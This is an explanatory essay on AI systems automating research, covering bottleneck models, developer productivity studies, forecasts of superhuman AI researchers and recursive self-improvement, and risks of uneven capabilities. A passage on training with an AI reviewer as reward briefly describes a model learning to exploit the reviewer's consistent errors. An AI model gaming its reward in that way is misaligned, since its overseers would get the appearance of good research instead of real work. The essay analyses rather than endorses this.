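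Alternatively, judgement may be the next ability that developers will train. That would be consistent with the failure of instructions, since telling a model to be good at mathematics never worked as well as training it on mathematics. Training has already improved part of judgement. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on past results, it became much better than off-the-shelf models at predicting which of two research methods would work. Such training is possible because the literature contains thousands of comparisons with known outcomes.

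Developers could train AI researchers on whole projects by using an AI reviewer's judgements as the reward. This could work if models are better at recognising poor research than at producing good research, which Kirgis and colleagues suggest may already be the case. But both papers in their study were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Yamada and colleagues found that their own AI reviewer agreed with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agreed with each other, by a measure that gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers. But on papers from 2025, it erred more towards acceptance than people in the NeurIPS comparison did. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for people, and rejected 17% of the papers that the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for people.

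Suppose 5% of a system's papers deserve acceptance. The AI reviewer would pass about 4 of every 5 good papers but also about half of the bad ones, so only 8% of the papers it passed would be good. Human reviewers with the error rates above would do slightly better, at 13%. Training can still work with some random error in the rewards if there are enough examples. Consistent errors are worse, because the model learns to produce whatever the reviewer wrongly accepts.

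The second reading seems more likely for interpreting results than for choosing what to study. Developers can create datasets with known flaws, ask a model what the results mean and score its answers, and they could do this thousands of times. They could also train a model to decide when to abandon an approach, by simulating projects in which some approaches are dead ends. Whether these skills would carry over to real research is uncertain, for the same reasons that Cotra and Narayanan disagree about training in simulated environments. Nobody has shown a comparable way to score a model's choice of research question.

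Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models. If the newer agents still abandon good ideas after weak experiments, better general ability has not been enough to fix the problem. If they get papers accepted, it will matter whether their developers had trained them on whole projects or only on problems with checkable answers. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, partly because an expert has to grade each one.

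## How much research speeds up when only some stages do

If AI systems become much faster at reading, coding and analysis but people still have to choose what to pursue, the whole project speeds up much less than those stages do. Several simple formulas estimate the overall speedup, but their answers differ widely because they make different assumptions about how the stages fit together.

### Amdahl's law

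Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, comes from the study of computer programs. If a fraction p of the total time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a project has five stages of equal length and four of them become 100 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of its original time, so it is 4.8 times faster. Even if those four stages took no time, the project would be only 5 times faster. Combining the 100-fold speedup of four stages with a doubling of the fifth stage's speed cuts the time to 0.108 of the original, which makes the project 9.3 times faster.

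Doubling the speed of the fifth stage at the outset would have saved only 10% of the time. Once the other stages have shrunk, the fifth takes up 96% of what remains, so doubling its speed nearly halves the total. In One Useful Thing, Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole technical system. He expects AI companies to concentrate on such problems and progress to come in sudden jumps as they solve them. If the fifth stage also became 100 times faster, the project would go from 4.8 to 100 times its original speed, and its overall pace beforehand would have given little warning of the change.

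Some bottlenecks don't depend on the AI system's capabilities. Mollick points out that even if AI produced ten times as many good drug candidates, clinical trials would still need time to recruit, dose and monitor patients, and regulators would still have to review the applications.

### The O-ring model

Amdahl's law assumes that every stage does its job. The O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer introduced in 1993, is about what happens when one doesn't. Its name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If any failed stage ruins the project, and the stages fail independently, the chance of success is the product of the stages' success rates:

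P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With four stages at 0.99 and one at 0.5, P is 0.48. Raising the weakest stage to 0.9 increases P to 0.86, while raising the other four to 1 increases it only to 0.50.

The model is too strict for some parts of research, since a literature search that misses one paper rarely ruins a project. It fits the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues better, because the agents' competent engineering did not make up for their poor judgement.

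### Reorganising the work

Both calculations change if people rearrange the work around a system's strengths. *On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay on the economics of uneven AI, gives each task to whichever of the human and the AI is better at it. The following success rates are invented:

| Who does the work | Each of the first four stages | Fifth stage | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
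| Person alone | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| The better of the two at each stage | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.86 |

An uneven system can therefore be very useful long before its weakest ability reaches human level. But splitting up the work takes extra effort, because someone has to build the scaffold and explain the project at each handover. Some stages are also hard to separate. If the person who interprets the results must also have done the analysis, they have to do both stages, and the chance of success falls to 0.70.

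Another option is to repeat the weak stage. Three independent attempts at the fifth stage include at least one success 87.5% of the time. If a checker can recognise success, this raises P from 0.48 to 0.84 without any human help. Proof search works this way. Without a checker, nobody knows which attempt to keep.

Reorganising a project changes the amount of slow work in Amdahl's calculation. If good predictions let a laboratory skip half its experiments, the fifth stage takes half as long although no robot works any faster, and the project is again 9.3 times faster. But if the laboratory has so many new hypotheses that it runs three times as many experiments, the project is only 1.6 times faster than it was originally, though the laboratory should also learn more.

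### When more hypotheses can replace experiments

Whether a laboratory can make up for a shortage of experiments with more hypotheses depends on how easily hypotheses substitute for experiments. Butter and margarine are close substitutes in most recipes, while car bodies and engines are complements, because extra bodies are useless without engines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

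Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give a formula for what happens when one stage produces A times as much and the effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much output initially depends on the earlier stage. If θ is 0.5, 1% more hypotheses raises output by about 0.5%. With θ at 0.5, a hundred times more hypotheses and the same number of experiments give:

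| Elasticity σ | Growth in output |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 time (no gain) |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how many hypotheses there are. At σ = 0.25, the ceiling is 1.26 times the original output. Having 2.8 times as many hypotheses would already raise output to 1.24 times the original, so the rest of the hundredfold increase adds almost nothing. After the hundredfold increase, doubling the number of experiments would double output.

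A way to judge hypotheses without running the full experiment raises the elasticity. Suppose the value of hypotheses follows a normal distribution, and a laboratory can test only the one that a model ranks highest. If the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, as Claude Opus 5.5's had in the machine-learning contests, the top-ranked hypothesis out of 10 is worth about as much as the best of four chosen at random and tested. The top-ranked one out of 1,000 is worth about as much as the best of fifty, so having a hundred times more hypotheses replaces dozens of experiments. With a correlation of 0.2, the top-ranked one out of 1,000 is worth only as much as the best of two or three.

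The calculation assumes that the extra 990 hypotheses are as varied and as good on average as the first ten. Language models tend to repeat themselves, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

### Faster coding and slower shipping

Software development is the best-documented case of one stage speeding up before the others. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the shared code, and a release is a version packaged for users.

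| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that this pattern corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. In their model, a modest improvement near the end of the process can be worth more than a large one at the start, because its effect passes through fewer bottlenecks.

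The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. A count of releases is a poor measure of their quality, and the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. An elasticity estimated for software may also be wrong for research.

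*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company whose technology chief had told them to double their pull requests within a year. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase came from company-wide changes. After allowing for these, the study's main estimate was that developers' output rose 1.46-fold after they adopted AI. The researchers consider this closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

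Colleagues then had to review the extra code, and the company dealt with this slow stage partly by skipping human review on more pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

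Skipping a check saves time in Amdahl's calculation but may lower one of the success rates in the O-ring product. He et al. found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. They warn that this measure misses many defects and does not account for code that becomes hard to maintain.

The wider evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request.

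### Biomedical research

Biology involves waiting that no AI system can shorten, such as the time cells take to grow. Hebenstreit and colleagues therefore add a fixed term to Amdahl's calculation:

Total time = (compressible time / acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

They divide a biomedical project into nine tasks. Eight are mainly cognitive: synthesising knowledge, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, analysing data, interpreting results, preparing the manuscript and publishing it. The ninth, running the experiments, is physical. From published speed-ups, they estimate that current AI could double the speed of both kinds of task, and that much more capable future systems could make the cognitive tasks 100 times faster and the physical one 25 times.

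Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of experiments, including 3 months of biological waiting.

| Scenario | Months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 36 | 1 time |
| Both kinds of work 2 times faster | 19.5 | 1.8 times |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster, experiments unchanged | 12.2 | 3 times |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster, experiments 2 times | 7.7 | 4.7 times |
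| Cognitive work 100 times faster, experiments 25 times | 3.6 | 10 times |

In the last scenario, waiting for the biology takes up 3 of the 3.6 months. If that wait were six months, the speed-up would be only 5.6 times. A field that studies whole animals over long periods would therefore gain much less than one that works with cells or computer models.

The factors of 100 and 25 come from the most favourable cases, where AI or robots did one well-defined task. Some of those cases, such as the chemistry robot that handled 16 samples at once, used weak baselines. Of the eight senior researchers who answered the study's survey, seven thought the estimate too high for generating hypotheses and running experiments, as did all seven who gave an answer on experimental design. They found large speed-ups more plausible for paperwork. Half accepted the estimate for manuscripts, and four of seven accepted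 it for ethics approval.

Even the paperwork may be harder to speed up than it looks. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite studies in which peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a round. Making the reading 100 times faster would save each reviewer less than six hours a round. Journals would have to change how they find and wait for reviewers to save most of the 17 weeks. All eight researchers also saw the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit.

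### What holds back AI research

AI research could speed up more than biology because it doesn't have to wait for cell cultures to grow. People disagree about which stage of AI research is the bottleneck.

Automating engineering could speed up research because researchers spend much of their time writing and fixing code, and faster coding would let them try more ideas. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each further 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. If agents can test those ideas cheaply, humans will no longer need to do most of that work.

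The same finding supports the case for judgement, since someone who could recognise the bad ideas in advance would also save most of the time spent. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the contest's code, and they made only small contributions, although people had already optimised it heavily. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think these agents have so far found only the easiest improvements.

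Computing power may limit how much research speeds up, because AI researchers test most ideas by training models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company's chips are already busy, writing a hundred times more experiment code mostly makes the queue for those chips longer. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some improvements in algorithms help mainly at large scale.

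Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which pose the same problem as hypotheses and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate it, which was inconclusive. They suggest that companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If doubling either one alone achieved little, the two would be strong complements, and the supply of chips would soon limit the gains from automating researchers' work.

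### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

AI that speeds up AI research helps to produce better AI, which may speed up research again. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, models this by assuming that AI research capability C improves in proportion to its current level:

dC/dt = kC

The result is exponential growth. Lermen notes that this assumes automated research can overcome limits on data, hardware and the speed of experiments, and that it can keep finding new ideas as they become harder to find. Growth is exponential only if improvement is exactly proportional to capability. If improvement rises less than proportionally, the growth rate falls over time, and if it rises more than proportionally, the growth rate rises.

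Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate which side of that line AI is on. They ask whether progress would accelerate with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their calculation follows one trip around the loop:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so each doubling of effort has come with a doubling of efficiency. Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability.
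2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make AI useful enough to double research effort again. This requires roughly 15% more research productivity per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The researchers spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required roughly a tenfold gain. They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seem to be getting stronger.

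The fourfold figure is staff members' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, the result would be about 4% per point. The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate they cite is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out revenue from better AI, which companies can spend on more chips.

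An uneven system could also set off a "growth spurt" that fades. Suppose training a model involves two processes that start out using equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one 100 times more efficient nearly doubles overall efficiency, but improving it further adds almost nothing. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

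Even a lasting acceleration could be confined to abilities that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could rapidly get better at mathematics, coding and optimising its own algorithms while improving only slowly at messier work. The narrow progress might still spread, for instance if a system optimising for benchmarks found a way for models to keep learning from a few examples after release.

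## Forecasts of narrow and general research systems

Forecasters disagreed about whether advanced AI would be narrow or general years before language models could do research. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described a model called Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, developers build many systems rather than one general agent. Each system does a bounded task, such as designing a chip or proving a theorem, and some of the tasks are parts of AI research. Progress speeds up because the services help people build better services, and no single system needs to handle the whole process or have goals of its own.

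Drexler was largely right about how people would use AI in research. Most research systems still cover two or three stages, and people still choose the goals. He was less right about how AI services would be built. Apart from specialists like AlphaFold, most use the same few general models in different scaffolds, so they are designed for narrow tasks even though the underlying models have broader abilities.

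When a specialised system is built around a general model, its lead may also be short. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. The best systems usually come from start-ups that build scaffolds for forecasting, but plain ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. The bounded service therefore came first, as Drexler's picture implies.

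In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, coined the name PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He said it could be one system or a collection, and might be narrower than what people usually mean by AGI. He thought PASTA could bring about transformative AI, and put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

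Karnofsky seems to have picked the right thing to watch, since AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. PASTA doesn't exist, and automated laboratories that choose their own experiments still work within limits people set. It's too early to check his probabilities.

### Coding and judgement as separate milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of more specific milestones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define them by what a company would be willing to give up:

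- With an automated coder, the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the best human researchers with no AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

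A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) needs exceptional ability in only one field, while a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) needs very high ability across all fields. A system could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still manage a hospital's finances poorly.

The project's model keeps research judgement separate from coding. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run, and judgement determines how much it learns from each one. The model multiplies these two quantities to get research effort. In an invented example, near-perfect coding agents let a company run only 1.5 times as many experiments, because its chips are already busy, while better judgement makes each experiment three times as valuable. Research effort is then 4.5 times as high, mostly because of judgement. An automated coder with mediocre judgement would therefore raise research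 effort much less than an SAR would.

To forecast when the automated coder would arrive, the AI Futures Project first extrapolated METR's time horizon. This was awkward because nobody knows what horizon such a system would need. Lifland estimated 125 years in the model's original documentation, as a discussion on the project's website confirms. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

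The same discussion goes over a toy model of why horizons might grow faster than exponentially. Suppose that an AI starts a task with a lead of L points over a person, because it can do so much immediately. After that, the person gains h points an hour and the AI gains a. The person catches up after

t = L / (h − a)

hours, and this crossing time acts as the AI's horizon. If L is 10 and h is 1, an AI that gains 0.5 points an hour has a horizon of 20 hours. At 0.9 points the horizon is 100 hours, and at 0.99 it is 1,000. If the AI gains as fast as the person, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite. Modest improvement in the AI's ability to keep making progress can therefore send the horizon from days to infinity.

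One reader, a physicist, objected that nobody works on a task for longer than a career, so a finite horizon would be enough to count as superhuman. The project team replied that its model can also represent this view. But the choice between the two curves changes the forecast greatly, and early data can't show which curve is right.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues therefore switched to a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and estimate how long it takes to double. If uplift were 3 and the automated coder milestone required 33, uplift minus 1 would have to double four times, from 2 to 32. Uplift is easier to relate to the milestone than a time horizon is, but the method depends on engineers knowing how much faster AI makes them.

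### The move to 2027

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a lot in a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50%. The new update reports that on 10 November every author thought an SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

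Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

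They then tried several ways to date the SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | late 2027 |
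| Self-reported uplift grows exponentially | mid-2028 |

The forecast dates are fairly close together, but the forecasting methods share much of their evidence. Several start from Anthropic's reports about its own work or from METR's estimate of how much the company has sped up. If those figures are too high, most of the dates are too early.

The February date also depends on an inference about judgement. The runs that match the speed-up typically put AI's research judgement in September 2026 at the level of a median researcher. That level wasn't measured but inferred, because the model can't explain the speed-up without judgement at about that level. If something else made Anthropic faster, the estimate is too high. It is also hard to reconcile with the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents abandoned good hypotheses after weak experiments. In a response included in ETV Bharat's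 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Objections to the new dates

METR itself named several weaknesses, according to Infobae. The benchmark index consists of easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that, after Anthropic's redactions, the report "is missing too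 much".

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. He suspects that computing power for experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI does. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In a model he borrows from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

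Tadepalli also doubts the uplift figures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the latest internal model made them 12 times as productive. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this answer into a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast under the same model of progress.

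The OpenAI question leaves out any help from GPT-5.2, which was already useful. If the effects in Tadepalli's explanation multiply, 1.24 and 1.12 together give about 1.4, which is below METR's interval for the benchmark index. His explanation therefore requires the true uplift to be higher than the OpenAI survey implies, and he does expect it to be somewhat higher.

Naam compares the forecasts with work inside AI companies. He finds that AI completes research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI (after a correction for badly specified tasks) and about 9 minutes long at Google, both at 80% reliability. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every four or five months, they would lag the benchmarks by roughly two years. Naam thinks the lag is growing.

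People who accept METR's estimate draw different conclusions from it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He now thinks the first is much more likely than he did before, and the second moderately more likely. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power stops any gain from extra research labour, but the shortage could still take effect later, at four or ten times the old speed. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

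### Whether the unevenness will last

Lifland and colleagues expect TED-AI to follow the SAR quickly. Zvi gives the usual reason, that a company with an SAR can use it to build better AI. Automated researchers would find and fix whatever their systems were bad at, so the unevenness would be temporary. A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that larger models have improved at nearly everything, so the weak abilities should eventually become good enough too.

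Toner argued in a talk in October 2025 that unevenness may well persist. She gave four sources for it.

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that are easy to check. This is harder for a task like planning a summer for several children around camps, friends and reviews, which takes little intellect but offers no obvious reward signal.

Some context is also hard to write down. A codebase is text, so a user can paste it straight into a model. By contrast, one of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown University manages grants through several clumsy portals with partly outdated guidance documents, and has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. A system built to handle all this would probably be useless at another university.

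A company that puts an agent on the open web, or an army that uses AI, also faces adversaries who want the system to fail, while a scientist using AI with a few students does not.

Her last source is physical work and the mental work that depends on having done it, such as the advice of an experienced laboratory scientist.

These four sources affect AI research much less than they affect most other work. AI research works with code and text, runs its experiments on computers, and takes place in a mostly cooperative setting. The main source that still applies is the difficulty of checking, because research judgement is hard to check. Toner's argument is therefore compatible with a fairly early SAR. It is much harder to reconcile with TED-AI arriving a few months later, because the other sources apply again as soon as the system is used outside the AI company. Tadepalli similarly argues that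 METR's report measured progress towards automating AI research, so it can't show that the step to general ability will be easy. Many people with longer timelines think that step needs data from other fields, which may be slow to collect.

Measurements support the importance of checking. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to verify than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a gap of about 4 times. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is 2 to 3 times shorter than on METR's. Within computing alone, the horizon is therefore something like 40 to 60 times longer on the easiest work to check than on ordinary company work.

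The evidence that unevenness is shrinking is weaker. The fall in the jaggedness index between two Gemini models is based on only two tests, so it just illustrates what a smoother profile would look like. The rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, because learning the rules of an unfamiliar game had looked like a lasting weakness.

An automated researcher could probably weaken Toner's second source too. If a model could keep learning from its daily work, an ability called continual learning, it might pick up a university's unwritten rules as a new employee does. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo expected researchers to have mostly solved continual learning by 2029 or 2030, though he was very uncertain. Some Anthropic employees had predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. But even a system that learns well needs access to the situations it would learn from, and an army or a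 chemistry laboratory may be slow to grant it.

Toner wants forecasters to pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and less to the end point. She doesn't claim that AI will never surpass people at most things, or that an uneven transition will be mild. Her emphasis on order seems right for research systems in particular, because a world in which AI automates mathematics and AI research three years before experimental biology is very different from one in which it automates all three in the same year.

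### A survey and a company target

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on general forecasting questions. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, so doubling the computing power and using algorithms that need half as much is a fourfold increase.

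This condition is demanding because effective compute grows multiplicatively, so tripling the pace means cubing the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year instead.

| Condition | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outdoes human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

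Evidence about long projects moved the superforecasters' forecasts most of the way to the specialists', which hardly changed. A superhuman score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, changed neither group's forecasts much, since many participants already expected it by 2027. The remaining disagreement was over the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. For each event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the specialists' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close the gap.

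With 18 participants, one or two people can shift a median noticeably, and METR presents the results as only suggestive. METR's estimate for Anthropic is still below the threefold pace. If each point on the benchmark index corresponds to the same multiple of effective compute, the company would need to progress about 50% faster and sustain that pace for two years.

Forecasters who give very different dates may also have different milestones in mind. If one of them defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a single occupation that is hard to automate delays the date, however fast AI research goes. Someone who agrees with Toner could consistently expect an SAR before 2030 and this kind of AGI decades later.

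The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of an AI researcher able to "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028. That target is less demanding than an SAR, because a system could further progress without being better than the best human team.

### Forecasts that have resolved

The predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025 were somewhat too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they revised the estimate to about 75% based on preliminary analysis. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up of AI research, which drives the scenario, was at 17% of its predicted level.

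If METR is right, the same quantity was five months ahead of the scenario by November. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. So within about a year, forecasters who follow this closely went from expecting too much to expecting too little. Their error could reverse again, which is a reason to treat the 2027 dates as tentative.

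Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", a general system that its chief executive Dario Amodei describes as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this prediction into a testable claim and judged it unlikely to come true. An AI that excels at mathematics and coding but designs poor experiments would not meet Amodei's description.

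### Observations that would separate the views

If an SAR arrives, the delay before TED-AI will be the clearest test of whether AI abilities stay uneven. Those who expect automated research to fix AI's weak abilities should expect a delay of months. On Toner's view it could take years, with laboratory work, institutional work and work against adversaries among the last areas to catch up.

The gap between horizons on different kinds of task may show earlier whether progress is general or narrow. As AI takes over more of AI research, the 20-fold gap that Redwood Research estimated should shrink if AI is improving generally, and grow if training on checkable rewards is driving most of the progress. If developers had trained specifically for the harder tasks, though, a smaller gap might only reflect another narrow strength. Redwood Research thought that the gap between METR's tasks and company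 work was not growing quickly, while Naam thinks that the gap he describes between forecasts and real work is. They use different reliability levels and tasks, so repeating both comparisons on one set of tasks would help.

Some of the dispute over 2027 could be resolved without new experiments, because Anthropic knows how much computing power it has given to experiments since October 2025. If that amount rose no faster than before, Tadepalli's main alternative explanation fails, and if it doubled relative to trend, a good part of AI's apparent contribution disappears. OpenAI's survey question could also directly track progress toward an SAR, since a company with an SAR is defined as one that would give up all its human researchers before its AI. OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of headcount before going back to an older model.

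## Risks that arise from uneven abilities

An uneven system can become dangerous long before it reaches any of the general milestones that forecasters debate. A model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous even if it would run a hospital badly.

### Why developers set a threshold for each capability

An average score can hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer tracks a model's average score across ten abilities, each scored out of 100. If the model's score for breaking into computers rises from 50 to 95 while the other nine scores each fall by 5 points, the average stays the same. The jaggedness index wouldn't identify the spike either.

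Two of Anthropic's models show the same problem on a smaller scale. On the company's capability index, which combines many tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 169.12 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.93. Yet Anthropic (2026) estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is "well below" Opus 5.5 in the abilities needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and it restricts biology research more tightly on Opus 5.5. Someone who saw only the index would have little reason to treat the two models differently.

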